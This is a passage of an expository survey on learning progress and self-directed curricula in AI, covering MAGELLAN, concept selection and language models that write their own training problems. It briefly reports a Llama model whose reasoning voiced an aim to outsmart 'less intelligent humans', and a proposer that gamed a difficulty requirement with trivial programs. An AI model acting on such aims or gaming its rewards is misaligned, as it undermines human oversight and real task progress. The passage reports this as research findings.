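Gaven and colleagues tested MAGELLAN in Little-Zoo, a text-based world they designed for the purpose. Each goal combines an instruction with a set of objects. For the easiest goals, the agent must grasp something. It grows a plant by bringing water to a seed, a herbivore by bringing a grown plant to a baby herbivore, and a carnivore by bringing a grown herbivore to a baby carnivore. For example, "grow lion" is possible in a scene with water, a carrot seed, a baby cow and a baby lion. The agent waters the seed, feeds the carrot to the cow and then feeds the cow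 to the lion. This takes at least ten actions, and the agent is allowed fifteen.

If the water is missing, the goal is impossible, but the agent can't tell this from the instruction. Of the 25,000 training goals, 80% were impossible, 16% involved grasping, 3.2% growing plants, 0.7% growing herbivores, and 0.1% growing carnivores. An agent that chooses goals at random therefore wastes most of its time and almost never practises the hardest skill.

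The agent used Flan-T5, a language model with 248 million weights, and trained by reinforcement learning for 500,000 episodes. Gaven and colleagues compared four ways of choosing goals, running each one eight times with different random starting conditions (seeds). One version chose goals at random, another tracked progress separately for each goal, another tracked it for groups of goals that experts had defined, and the last used MAGELLAN. The researchers counted a category as mastered when the agent succeeded at more than 90% of the goals sampled from it.

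All four versions learned to grasp objects about equally well. MAGELLAN did better than random choice and goal-by-goal tracking in all three growing categories, and it was the only version to master everything without expert groups. The agent with goal-by-goal tracking never mastered carnivores. It tended to get stuck on one type of goal before moving to the next, whereas MAGELLAN began to choose herbivore goals soon after plant goals.

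Gaven and colleagues also checked the estimates on held-out goals. The errors below are the differences between predicted and actual success rates, averaged over training.

| Goals | MAGELLAN | Goal-by-goal tracking | Expert groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Grow plant | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| Grow herbivore | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Grow carnivore | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| Average | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.09 |

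Goal-by-goal tracking has no data on a new goal, so it assigns a competence of zero. That estimate was perfectly accurate for carnivore goals because the agent failed to learn them. MAGELLAN's estimates were nearly as accurate as those from expert groups, though both methods overestimated how well the agent would handle new carnivore goals.

In a further test, the researchers replaced all the training goals with new ones at ten points during training. When the agent was in the middle of learning to grow carnivores, MAGELLAN generalised to similar goals in the new set, and the agent continued about as well as the version with expert groups. When the agent had stopped making progress on any goal, MAGELLAN had nothing to generalise from, and the version with expert groups started making progress again sooner.

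Expert groups also led to faster learning in the main experiment. The competence estimates were about equally good, but the two versions made random choices differently. The expert version first picks one of five groups at random, so it lands on a carnivore goal one time in five. MAGELLAN picks at random from the whole list, where only about one goal in 1,000 is a carnivore goal and four in five are impossible. Because the experts had put all the impossible goals in one group, they had in effect given the agent information that MAGELLAN had to learn by trying goals.

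People also fixed much of MAGELLAN in advance, including the rules that produced the goals, the check for success, the learning algorithm, the number of saved copies and the schedule for random choice. In the full set of about 20 million goals, 92% are impossible. Gaven and colleagues made the problem somewhat easier by reducing this to 80%, because random exploration would otherwise have taken too long to find anything learnable. The agent chooses the order in which it practices the goals, but it cannot change the rule it uses to choose.

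The comparison with random choice comes close to the fair test described earlier, because the agent, the goals and the number of episodes stay the same. The amount of computation differs, however, because MAGELLAN also has to train its estimator. Gaven and colleagues advise against generalising from a small model in a controlled world to open-ended learning elsewhere.

Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026) later found a benefit from learning progress in a more complex game. In *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, they trained agents on 256 goals in Craftax, where players gather resources, make tools and fight creatures. Agents that chose goals by absolute learning progress did better across the whole set than agents that chose at random or preferred goals of medium difficulty. These agents weren't language models, so the benefit doesn't depend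 on MAGELLAN's particular design.

### Larger language models

Flan-T5 is tiny by current standards. Recent work on larger models often uses part of the idea, but rarely both measures the model's own change in competence and chooses practice accordingly. *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning* (2025) chooses categories of reasoning problems by their estimated learning gain. It estimates this gain from how strongly the model's current answers would change its weights, which favours problems the model solves half the time. *Rethinking the Sampling Criteria in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2025) matches problems to the model's current competence. Because both methods measure only current competence, neither would detect that a model had been solving a problem half the time for weeks without improving.

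*Manifold Bandits* (2026) is closer to MAGELLAN in one respect, because results on one problem also change the estimates for related problems.

*RECAST* (2026) compares an older and a newer copy of a model, as MAGELLAN does, but uses the result to change how the model learns rather than what it practises. The model answers questions about videos. After a stage of reinforcement learning, the method compares frozen copies from before and after the stage to see how the probability of each possible next token has changed. It then trains the model further in the same direction. For example, if the stage doubled a token's probability in some context, the next round of training favours that token even more, up to a limit. The comparison shows only that the model's behaviour has changed, so the method relies on the rewards having pushed it the right way.

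Two papers from October 2026 directly reward a model for another learner's progress. *Sherpa* (2026) trains a language model to teach, and its reward is the student's success rate after the lesson minus the rate before. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) trains tutors of 4 to 27 billion weights on a similar reward, with a fixed language model as the student. Both measure the student's progress rather than the tutor's, so this isn't self-inspection, but they show how easily a measure of progress can mislead. A tutor can raise a student's score by giving away the answer, so whether the reward favours teaching depends on how one measures what the student has learned. A system that measures its own progress has the same problem if it can raise its score without getting better at the task.

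### Charging for the cost of learning

MAGELLAN treats every practice episode as equally expensive. The piano student didn't, since she gave up some of her lessons because of their price. Csaky (2026), in *Artificial Agency Program*, proposes an agent that would weigh its learning progress against its costs. At each step the agent receives

learning progress − observation cost − energy cost − computation cost − memory cost

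and each cost has a weight that sets how much it matters. Suppose one experiment would improve the agent's predictions by 12 units at a cost of 9, and another would improve them by 10 at a cost of 4. The agent should choose the smaller improvement, because it leaves a net gain of 6 instead of 3.

Csaky measures progress in prediction, as Schmidhuber did. The agent compares the errors of two successive versions of its own world model on the same stretch of later observations. Neither version has trained on those observations, so memorising past data earns no reward.

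The proposal includes five hypotheses and describes what would count against each. One, which concerns self-inspection directly, predicts that an agent that decides for itself how to divide a fixed budget between observing, acting and thinking will do better than one with a fixed schedule. If a well-tuned fixed schedule does just as well, making those decisions uses more resources than the benefits justify. Other hypotheses include the predictions that learning progress and control over the environment will usually increase together, and that agents will spend resources on better sensors when these help them learn. Csaky calls the paper a working draft, and it sets out a research agenda without experimental results. Someone would also have to choose the weights, and an agent with a high penalty on computation would behave quite differently from one with a low penalty.

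### Can a learner tell in advance what will be worth learning?

All these systems measure progress only after the learner has worked on a task. Herrmann and Schmidhuber, in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, consider this a serious obstacle to open-ended learning, because a system with endless possible tasks has to choose among them before it knows how any will turn out. They give three reasons why it is difficult to train a predictor of future progress. The right answer keeps changing, since a task that was instructive last week may be boring today. Each example is slow to obtain, because it may take a full round of training to see whether a task was worth trying. And when a system learns from many examples at once, it is hard to tell which of them helped.

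They then ask whether past progress is at least a reasonable guide. In their mathematical model, a learner searches for shorter and shorter programs that reproduce some data. Each time it finds a shorter one, it has discovered a pattern. They ask how likely the learner is to make another discovery if its last one was some time ago.

The chance of another discovery after an unsuccessful search depends on what kind of data the world contains. Herrmann and Schmidhuber consider three assumptions about this. Two of them favour short data or data that short programs can produce. Under these, the chance roughly halves with each additional bit of complexity that the learner explores without progress. The third favours data that programs can produce quickly, and the chance is then close to zero from the start.

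The mathematical results involve running times far beyond any real computer, so Herrmann and Schmidhuber also ran experiments on three very simple computing systems. They ran every program up to a certain length, between 34 million and 2.3 billion programs per system, for up to 100,000 steps each. In all three systems, recent progress predicted further progress, and the expected gain shrank as the time since the last discovery grew.

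This supports the assumption behind MAGELLAN, which compares copies of its estimator from a limited recent period. But compressing strings is very different from growing lions, and the authors expect subjects such as biology or the weather to keep yielding discoveries for longer than their model predicts. Their result also doesn't help with a goal like C in the table, where the agent has made no progress.

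MAGELLAN can guess about such a goal if it resembles others that the agent is learning. Pappalardo and colleagues instead use a language model's general knowledge. Before training, the language model is given descriptions of all the goals and predicts which skills would help with which others, and which skills would show that the agent is ready for a goal. During training, the method combines these predictions with the agent's measured competence. For example, an agent that has never collected 64 pieces of wood starts to get practice at it once it can collect 32.

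The judgements about which skills help with others address a separate weakness. Choosing the goal with the most progress is best only if all goals matter equally and practising one never affects the others, but a goal may be worth learning mainly because it leads to something else. When the agent had a single target, adding both kinds of judgement to absolute learning progress raised its average success from 2% to 44% at reaching a dungeon, from 0% to 17% at collecting 64 pieces of wood, and from 0% to 79% at placing a furnace. Most of the benefit came from the judgements about which skills help with others.

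The comparison makes plain learning progress look weaker than it usually is. Only one goal counted, so plain learning progress had no way to choose among the other 255 and practised them at random. When all 256 goals counted equally, the full method learned slightly faster at first but ended up about level with plain learning progress. It kept an advantage only for agents that could reuse a skill learned for one goal as a step towards another. Those agents averaged 31.3% success with the full method and 25.5% with plain learning progress.

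Pappalardo and colleagues also shuffled the goals in the language model's map of which skills help with which. Some of the benefit remained, partly because in the successful runs the shuffled map still happened to favour useful preliminary skills. The language model made its judgements only once, before training, so the agent could use its experience to decide when to apply them but not to correct them.

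## Choosing which variables to learn about

The robots and agents described so far measured their progress on things people had chosen for them. The two-wheeled robot predicted its distance from a toy because its designers had decided that distance mattered, and MAGELLAN's goals came from rules its designers wrote. A learner without this help must first find its own variables and goals. Thórisson points out that a goal has to refer to variables, and that checking progress requires an explicit goal. A learner can't practise moving a ball, for example, until it represents where the ball is.

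A variable is anything that can take different values over time. In *Cumulative Learning With Causal-Relational Models*, Thórisson and Talbot (2018) distinguish all the variables in an environment (V) from those an agent can observe (V<sub>o</sub>) and those it can change (V<sub>m</sub>). A robot in a kitchen might face these four:

| Variable | Can the robot observe it? | Can the robot change it? |
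|---|---|---|
| Position of a cup | Yes | Yes |
| Daylight through the window | Yes | No |
| Temperature inside the fridge | No | Yes, by leaving the door open |
| Pressure in the gas pipe | No | No |

Hidden variables can make an orderly world look random, so what counts as noise depends partly on what the learner measures. Suppose the robot bakes the same loaf at the same setting every day, and the loaf sometimes burns because the gas pressure varies. A robot that follows learning progress will find none and turn to something else, as it would with static on a television. If it had a pressure gauge, it could learn the pattern.

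Thórisson and Talbot say, however, that people must give any learner at least one goal, a model linking that goal to something observable, a model for acting on something changeable, and one action to take. It remains unclear how much the learner can choose after that.

### Finding the controllable parts of an image

In *Unsupervised Learning of Goal Spaces for Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration*, Péré, Sigaud and colleagues (2018) had a simulated robot arm learn a compressed description of what it saw and choose its goals from that description. With one object in the scene, the arm explored as well as it did with variables the researchers had defined by hand. Laversanne-Finot, Péré and Oudeyer (2018) then added a distractor, an object the arm could see but not affect, in *Curiosity Driven Exploration of Learned Disentangled Goal Spaces*.

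The simulated arm has seven joints and is in a scene with two balls. It can grasp and move one ball, while the other moves at random. The system receives only 64-by-64-pixel images, and nobody tells it which ball the arm can move.

To train the system's vision, the researchers first generated images with the balls in random positions. They then trained a neural network to compress each image into ten numbers and rebuild the image from them. Such networks, called variational autoencoders, often mix several properties in each number, so the same number changes when either ball moves. The researchers used a variant, the β-VAE, because its training favors numbers that vary independently. In the resulting "disentangled" description, two numbers gave the position of the movable ball, two gave the position of the distractor, and the other six carried almost no information. A fixed rule then sorted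 the ten numbers into five pairs.

Next, the system learns to act. It picks a pair and a target value for each of its two numbers. It looks up the earlier movement whose result came closest to the target and tries a slightly altered version. It then calculates

progress = distance of the earlier result from the target − distance of the new result from the target

where the earlier result comes from its attempt at the most similar goal. If that attempt ended 0.5 from the target and the new one ends 0.2 from it, the progress is 0.3. A running average of these values gives each pair an interest score. Like MAGELLAN, the system usually chooses in proportion to these scores and sometimes at random, here 10% of the time.

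Laversanne-Finot and colleagues compared several versions of the system over 20 runs of 10,000 attempts each. One version moved the arm at random. The others chose goals, either from the whole description or from one pair of variables at a time, selected according to progress. These versions used the disentangled description, an ordinary "entangled" one, or the true positions of the balls. The researchers divided the scene into a grid of 900 squares and counted how many the movable ball visited. The arm could reach about 80% of the squares.

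Every version that chose goals explored more than random movement. With the disentangled description, choosing pair by pair worked much better than choosing from the whole description, and about as well as using the true positions. Choosing pair by pair made exploration worse with the entangled description, because each pair contained only part of the information about the movable ball.

With the disentangled description, the interest scores also showed which ball the arm could control. Interest was high only for the pair of variables that tracked the movable ball, so the system largely ignored the distractor. With the entangled description, the scores drifted and no pair stood out. The researchers, not the system, identified the high-interest pair as describing a ball.

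This shows that a measure of progress can identify controllable variables, but not how much the measure improved exploration. The successful version differed from its closest alternative both in splitting the description into pairs and in choosing among the pairs by progress. Splitting helps by itself, because the distractor's movements no longer interfere when the system looks up an earlier movement. A version that chose among the same five pairs at random would have separated the two effects.

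The researchers had also made much of the choice in advance. Their training images covered all positions of both balls, including positions of the distractor that the arm could never have produced. They grouped the numbers in pairs, which suited objects with two coordinates. The difference in the balls' sizes also helped the network encode them separately, because it tends to encode the larger one first. Balls of equal size might not have separated so cleanly.

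### What followed

Later work removed some of this help. In *Intrinsically Motivated Exploration of Learned Goal Spaces*, Laversanne-Finot, Péré and Oudeyer (2021) used a real robot arm and a tennis ball. One version learned its description from images it collected during 2,000 random attempts, and it found new ball positions faster once it began choosing goals. Choosing among parts of the description by learning progress gave no advantage this time. The researchers attributed this to the lack of a distractor.

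*Hierarchically Organized Latent Modules for Exploratory Search in Morphogenetic Systems* (Etcheverry, Moulin-Frier and Oudeyer, 2020) shows that the initial choice of variables strongly affects what a search finds. The study used a program to search for patterns in Lenia, a simulated world in which simple rules produce lifelike shapes. When the program used a single description of the patterns, it found ones that varied a great deal under that description but much less under others. The paper's remedy is a program that starts with one description and splits it into two more specialised ones when its error in rebuilding images stops falling. This program uses a measurement of its own learning to determine when to add variables, although people wrote the rule for splitting.

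More recent methods look for controllable variables without measuring learning progress. *From Pixels to Factors* (2025), for example, recovers them from high-dimensional observations by contrastive learning, which trains a network to tell related examples from unrelated ones. In *Discovering What You Can Control* (Liu, Cheng and Bogdan, 2026), the agent first spends 32,000 steps experimenting, with a simple pattern of actions in some runs and random actions in others. If a sensor reading behaves differently in the two sets of runs, it probably depends on what the agent does. The agent ignores all other readings in later training. In the hardest version of a simulated reaching task, an agent scored 907 with this filter and 8 without it, while an agent that was told which readings to use scored 925. The filter made no difference in an easy walking task.

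Some variables matter even though the agent can't control them. The kitchen robot can't change the daylight, but it should probably notice when the room is too dark to use a knife. *CF-JEPA* (2026) plans using only the controllable part of its world model, on the assumption that the uncontrollable part contains only distractions. That was true of the wandering ball, but it won't be true of everything an agent can't control.

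### Representational Empowerment

A learner may also need concepts that no single sensor reading supplies, such as "locked" or "is the key for". *What Is Worth Representing?* (Dai, Gopnik and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to decide which concepts to add to a model and which to keep for later tasks. It builds on "empowerment", an established measure of control that is high when an agent's actions can reliably bring about many different states of the world. Representational Empowerment applies the same idea to the agent's model, and is high when edits to the model, such as adding or removing a concept, can reliably lead to many different future models.

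In symbols,

RepEmp(z) = max I(U; Z<sub>T</sub> | Z<sub>0</sub> = z)

where z is the agent's present model together with its library of saved concepts, U is a sequence of T edits, and Z<sub>T</sub> is the model and library after those edits. I stands for mutual information, which measures how much the choice of edits determines the result, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing the edits. If four possible edits always lead to four different models, RepEmp is 2 bits. If all four lead to the same model, it is zero.

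Two models can differ in wording and still be equally useful, so Dai and colleagues compare models by which goals the agent achieves when it plans with them. If the agent can achieve the same goals with all four models in the example, this version of the measure is also zero.

When the possible concepts and goals are too numerous to list, they replace the measure with a simpler score:

score = validity × total gain in success rate − cost

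Validity is the estimated chance that the concept works, and the gain is measured on sampled goals that the agent can't yet achieve but might with the concept. Suppose a concept has a validity of 0.9 and raises success at one such goal from 0 to 0.8. With the cost of 0.5 that Dai and colleagues used, it scores 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.22, and the agent keeps it if it also proves reliable in repeated tests. If it raised success only to 0.4, it would score −0.14 and the agent would reject it. The score resembles learning progress, but it compares success with and without a concept instead of before and after practice.

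Two components do the work:

1. The Curator proposes changes to the model. It also sets test goals, some that the change should make possible and some that the agent could already achieve.
2. The Curator plans how to reach each goal, and the Actor carries out the plans and reports what happened.
3. The Curator scores the change and accepts or rejects it.
4. Before the next environment, the Curator removes concepts from the library that are unreliable, redundant or too narrow.

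### Three tests of the idea

In the first experiment, seventy adults investigated flasks whose temperature, colour and weight affected one another. At each step they changed one property and chose whether to see the effects in coarse (two levels), medium (four) or fine (eight) detail. Finer readings distinguished more values but were noisier. Participants chose medium 43% of the time, fine 38% and coarse 19%, and their use of medium rose from 35% in the first task to 46% in the last.

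In the main analysis, RepEmp predicted these choices better than information gain did. Information gain counts any reduction in uncertainty about the world, whether or not it helps with a goal. But the result depended on assumptions about how participants updated their beliefs. Across 12 sets of assumptions, RepEmp was the best predictor more often than any other rule, but its typical improvement over a baseline of habits and personal preferences was close to zero. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that people choose as RepEmp predicts.

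In the second experiment, simulated agents used the rules to try to discover the causal links among ten variables. The agents below all used the same rule for choosing what to change and differed only in how they chose the level of detail. The score, called F1, is 1 if an agent finds every true link and reports no false ones.

| Rule for choosing the level of detail | F1 on held-out tasks |
|---|---|
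| RepEmp | 0.703 |
| Information gain | 0.425 |
| Random choice | 0.376 |

RepEmp clearly outperformed information gain, but information gain was a weak baseline here because it rated the three levels of detail almost equally and so chose each about a third of the time. Agents that always used medium detail scored 0.708, so the benefit of RepEmp was that it found a good level without having one set in advance. It failed to do this when coarse readings were the most reliable, choosing fine detail 91% of the time and scoring only 0.139, while agents that always used coarse detail scored 0.520. Dai and colleagues explain that RepEmp favours detail that could help with goals, which isn't always the detail that best reveals causal links.

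In the third experiment, a language model, DeepSeek-R1 with 70 billion weights, proposed concepts and actions in place of a fixed menu. The agent was tested on two kinds of simple grid game, BabyAI and Zelda. The Curator kept general actions such as "acquire key then proceed" and rejected narrow ones such as picking up an object at a particular position. On held-out games, it succeeded 47% of the time in BabyAI and 48% in Zelda, compared with 3% and 6% for a version that kept every reliable proposal.

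Those two versions shared the same proposer, budget and reliability checks, so the comparison shows that selection matters. Keeping only the most frequently used concepts might also have worked, so the comparison doesn't show that this particular score is needed. Dai and colleagues ran each version three times, call the results preliminary, and did not test information gain in these games.

This method needs goals to judge which variables are useful, even though a learner can't state goals until it has variables. The problem appeared in a held-out game that required the agent to put one object next to another and a third next to a fourth. The language model had never proposed a training goal about how two objects relate, so the concept "next to" helped with none of the training goals and the Curator rejected it. Every method succeeded less than 15% of the time on this game.

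The agent in the grid games had more choice over its variables than the robot arm did, because it could add concepts instead of only selecting from ten numbers. It also started with more information, since the games supplied objects labelled by type and the language model supplied concepts learned from human writing. Dai and colleagues chose the planning language, the penalty for each concept and the thresholds for keeping one. The arm started with only pixels, but its designers had arranged the scene so that the useful variables were easy to find.

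### Variables about the learner itself

All these systems choose variables in the outside world. A system could also choose what to measure about itself. The piano student did this when she began to consider the price of her lessons without being told to. An AI system might notice that it forgets skills after long training sessions and start recording how long each session lasts.

No published experiment seems to show a system choosing among possible measurements of itself, such as its errors, forgetting or memory use, and learning better because of the choice. The closest case is *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), in which programs built around a language model edit their own code, including the code that makes the edits. Their instructions were only to modify any part of the program, and some of them added tracking of their own performance, but the researchers had set the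 tests that produced the scores. Zhang and colleagues also did not test the programs with only the tracking removed, so its contribution is unknown.

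## Language models that write their own training problems

MAGELLAN's agent could practise only goals produced by its designers' rules. Language models can write new problems, and since 2025 several research groups have trained models mostly on problems the models wrote themselves. In the training loop, a proposer writes a problem, a solver tries to answer it, and a verifier checks whether the answer is right. The proposer and the solver are usually the same language model with different prompts, or two copies of it. The verifier can be an ordinary program. In *Survive or Collapse* (2026), for example, a code environment finds the correct answer to each problem by running a program, and a "data gate" then determines whether the problem enters the training pool.

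In asymmetric self-play, a language model in effect plays against itself in two roles, a proposer that writes problems and a solver that tries to answer them. The solver earns a reward for each correct answer. The proposer earns one for problems that are hard for the solver but that it can sometimes solve. If the proposer earned a reward whenever the solver failed, it could write impossible problems. As the solver improves, familiar problems become too easy to earn the proposer much, so it has to write harder ones.

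The proposer's reward involves self-inspection because it depends on the solver's success rate, a measure of the system's own competence, and affects what the system trains on next.

### Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a single language model to write and solve puzzles about short Python programs. Each puzzle is built from a program, an input and an output. Suppose the program doubles a number and adds one, so that an input of 3 gives 7. The system can turn this into three types of task:

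| Task | What the solver sees | What it must produce |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | The program and the input 3 | The output, 7 |
| Abduction | The program and the output 7 | An input that gives 7 |
| Induction | Some inputs with their outputs, and a short description | A program that also gives the right outputs for hidden inputs |

Training works as follows:

1. The researchers supply one program, which returns its input unchanged. The model writes an initial stock of problems from there.
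2. In each round, the model looks at up to six of its earlier problems and writes new ones that differ from them. For induction, it takes an existing program and writes new inputs and a description.
3. A checker runs each new program and rejects any that crash or return nothing. It also rejects programs that use certain Python modules, including those for random numbers, the time and hashing (scrambling data into a code that looks random). It runs deduction and abduction programs twice and rejects them if the outputs differ.
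4. The model attempts each new problem eight times, and its success rate determines the proposer's reward.
5. The model solves a batch of problems and Python checks the answers. Training then adjusts one set of weights using the rewards from both roles.

If the solver always fails or always succeeds, the proposer's reward is zero. Otherwise,

proposer's reward = 1 − success rate

| Successes in eight attempts | Success rate | Proposer's reward |
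|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 |

The proposer therefore receives the highest reward for problems that the solver rarely gets right. Every valid problem joins the stock regardless of its reward, so the measurement affects later practice only by changing how the model writes problems.

Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on nine benchmarks in coding and mathematics. A version of the language model Qwen2.5 specialised for code, with seven billion weights, improved its average score from 40.2 to 50.4. The best model trained on problems that people had collected used 57,000 problems and scored 48.6.

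This comparison somewhat favors Absolute Zero, because the two models had different starting points. The model that scored 48.6 started from the general version of Qwen2.5, and Absolute Zero reached only 46.8 when it started from that version. Among models that started from the code version, Absolute Zero led by about six points. In mathematics alone, its best average at this size was 39.1, while the best model trained on collected problems reached 45.8. Self-written problems can evidently replace thousands of collected ones, but the results don't show that they are better.

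Zhao and colleagues tested how much the difficulty reward contributed by training only the solver role, not the proposer role. The average score fell from 46.8 to 45.4. When they trained both roles but stopped showing the proposer its earlier problems, the average fell from 46.8 to 43.8. Showing the proposer its earlier problems therefore helped more than training it on measured difficulty, and they concede that training the proposer may not be the most critical part of the method.

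People still did much of the goal-setting. Zhao and colleagues chose Python, the types of task, the prompts, the banned modules and the formula for difficulty. The model could choose which program to write a puzzle about, but it could only practise on puzzles about programs.

Training also has less supervision when people don't write the problems. When Zhao and colleagues trained a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, its reasoning once included the aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They concluded that such systems still need oversight.

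### Why a medium success rate isn't learning progress

The proposer's reward measures how often the solver succeeds now, not how much it improves, although Zhao and colleagues describe the proposer as learning to write tasks that "maximize its own learning progress". For example, if a problem asks whether a coin tossed yesterday landed heads, the solver can only guess, so it will be right about half the time however long it practises. The table compares this problem with two others, before and after practice on similar problems.

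| Problem | Successes before | Successes after | Proposer's reward before practice | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A puzzle with a method the solver can learn | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| The coin toss | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A puzzle just out of reach | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0 | 0.25 |

The coin toss earns as much reward as the learnable puzzle and more than the puzzle just out of reach, although there is nothing to learn from it. This is a form of the noisy-TV problem, in which an agent rewarded for seeing things it can't predict keeps watching random static, except that here the reward goes to a problem that can only be guessed.

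Absolute Zero's checker rejects programs with random outputs, and the ban on hashing removes an easy way to imitate randomness. A program could still put a number through a long series of multiplications and report whether one digit of the result is odd. A solver that can't do the calculation would guess, and the proposer would get a reward of 0.5. With eight equally likely answers instead of two, the reward would be higher because the solver would be right less often.

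The system could measure progress by giving the same problem to an older and a newer copy of the solver, much as MAGELLAN compares two copies of its estimator. This would require about twice as many attempts per problem.

### Agreement in place of a checker

Absolute Zero works only where a program can check the answers. Two systems from August 2025 avoid this requirement by sampling several answers to each question and treating the most common one as correct.

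In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) gave a model with three billion weights a single prompt naming a topic, such as algebra word problems. The model writes a question as the proposer, then answers it four times as the solver. The solver gets a reward of 1 for each answer that matches the majority. The proposer gets a reward of 1 unless all four answers agree or all four differ. For programming problems, the proposer also writes five tests for each problem, and the solver's reward is the share of tests its program passes.

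| Held-out test | Before training | Proposer never trained | Proposer trained every five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit multiplication | 79.1% | 93.4% | 94.8% |
| Linear equations | 44.0% | 56.3% | 60.0% |
| Programming | 32.0% | 34.3% | 39.1% |

Most of the improvement in multiplication and linear equations came without training the proposer. In multiplication, training it added 1.4 points, which is less than the variation between runs. Some of the improvement also had little to do with mathematics. When Chen and colleagues rewarded the solver only for putting its answer in the right format, its score on linear equations still rose to 55.3%. All the scores after training are also somewhat inflated, because each is the best test result from 100 training steps.

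Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, used two copies of a model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers each one ten times. If p is the share of answers that match the most common one, then

difficulty reward = 1 − 2 × |p − 0.5|

The Challenger's reward is 1 when five of the ten answers agree, 0.6 when seven agree, and zero when all ten do. A penalty for writing many similar questions lowers this reward. The Challenger then writes 8,000 questions, and R-Zero uses the same measure of agreement to select the Solver's training questions, keeping only those where between three and seven answers agree.

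After one round, a four-billion-parameter model scored 3.7 points higher in mathematics when its training questions came from a trained Challenger rather than an untrained one. For an eight-billion-parameter model, the difference was 1.5 points. This is better evidence that the difficulty reward helps than Absolute Zero provides, though the benefit was again modest. Removing the rule that selected questions by agreement lowered the four-billion-parameter model's final mathematics score by 1.7 points, and removing the penalty for similar questions lowered it by 3.3.

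Both systems can reward a wrong answer because the model gives it most often. If six of ten answers contain the same mistake, training rewards those six and discourages the other four, even if one of them is right. One of Chen and colleagues' samples shows how this could happen. The proposer wrote 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111, and the solver answered 235 because it had rounded 384 ÷ 104 down to 3. The correct answer is about 235.7. If the solver usually rounds down, training on the majority vote will teach it to do so every time. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that nothing inside the system can correct such a consistent error.

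Using agreement to measure success also makes the coin toss a bigger problem. In R-Zero, a question that splits the answers evenly between heads and tails earns the maximum difficulty reward and passes the selection rule. Suppose six of the ten answers are heads. Training then favours heads, and eventually the Solver may answer heads every time. Agreement has risen from 60% to 100%, so the Solver seems to have mastered the question. Rewarding progress instead of difficulty wouldn't help, because the rise in agreement would be mistaken for progress.

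In both systems, people chose the subject and decided what counted as a good question. Chen and colleagues also had to revise their prompts by hand to keep the questions within a suitable range and in the right format. They note that the system has no safeguard to keep its questions reasonable, safe or relevant.

### Early peaks and trivial problems

Huang and colleagues trained models of three sizes with R-Zero, tested them on mathematics every 15 steps, and found that the models did not keep improving. In principle, they should keep improving if the proposer keeps finding problems at the edge of the solver's ability.

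| Training steps | 0.6 billion weights | 1.7 billion weights | 4 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.8 | 32.7 | 42.6 |
| 15 | 27.4 | 39.2 | 48.1 |
| 30 | 27.2 | 39.2 | 48.4 |
| 45 | 25.1 | 37.0 | 49.1 |
| 60 | 25.2 | 38.3 | 46.5 |

Most of the improvement came in the first 15 steps. By step 60, all three models had declined from their peaks but still scored well above where they started. The largest model peaked last, so greater size seems to delay the decline but not prevent it.

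Increasingly inaccurate training labels may partly explain the decline. R-Zero's Solver learns from majority answers. VentureBeat reported that 79% of these were correct in the first round, and that the share fell as the Challenger wrote harder questions. Training the Solver on the same questions with correct answers would show how much of the decline the wrong labels caused.

*Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) points out that programming tests can also be unreliable, because they cover only some cases. A faulty program can pass them, and the error can spread to later rounds. The paper's system replaces the tests with formal verification, which requires a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification. This system kept improving over several rounds.

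But better checking doesn't guarantee good problems. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) ran a similar loop for longer than earlier work had and found that the problems got worse when the proposer's reward depended only on the solver's performance. A problem can be hard because it is badly written or needlessly complicated, and the solver's success rate doesn't distinguish such problems from hard ones worth practising.

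Zhao and colleagues saw a different failure in a variant of Absolute Zero that they later dropped. To make problems progressively harder, they required some new programs to build on earlier ones. The model often met this requirement by writing a program that simply returned the earlier program's result, which made the problem no harder. The main version of Absolute Zero did not have this requirement, and its larger models were still improving after 200 training steps.

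### Learnable information gain

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, propose that these failures all occur because the loop produces more data without giving the model more to learn. They count *Dr. Zero* (2026), which trains search agents on questions the agents write themselves, among the systems that peaked early. They also describe Absolute Zero as generally tending to write trivial problems, which goes beyond what Zhao and colleagues reported.

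Their definition starts from the idea that learning a pattern makes data shorter to describe, which also underlies Steunebrink and colleagues' account of curiosity. Suppose an observer with a limited size and a limited amount of computation wants to describe some data X. It can use any model P within those limits, and it looks for the one with the smallest total

description length = |P| + E[log 1/P(X)]

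Here |P| is the length of the model, and the other term is the average length of whatever the model can't predict. If P* is the best model, |P*| is the learnable information in the data, which Liu and colleagues call epiplexity.

A long list of coin tosses contains almost no learnable structure. No model can predict the tosses, so the best model is very short and leaves them all unexplained. One easy sum repeated a thousand times also contains very little, because a short model predicts it perfectly. A varied set of problems that share a method contains more, because the observer needs a longer model to capture the method. The amount also depends on the observer, since a sequence produced by a complicated rule looks random to an observer that can't compute the rule.

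Learnable information gain is an increase in learnable information from one round of self-written problems to the next. Liu and colleagues consider it necessary for lasting improvement.

They estimate it by training an observer model on the problems. For each token, they record how surprising it is when the observer first processes it, then subtract how surprising it is after training. A token that takes 5 bits to encode at first and 2 bits afterwards adds 3 bits to the total. This is close to Schmidhuber's 1991 definition of learning progress, since both measure how much prediction improves. A model can also reduce surprise by memorising, so they use held-out problems to decide when in training to take the estimate.

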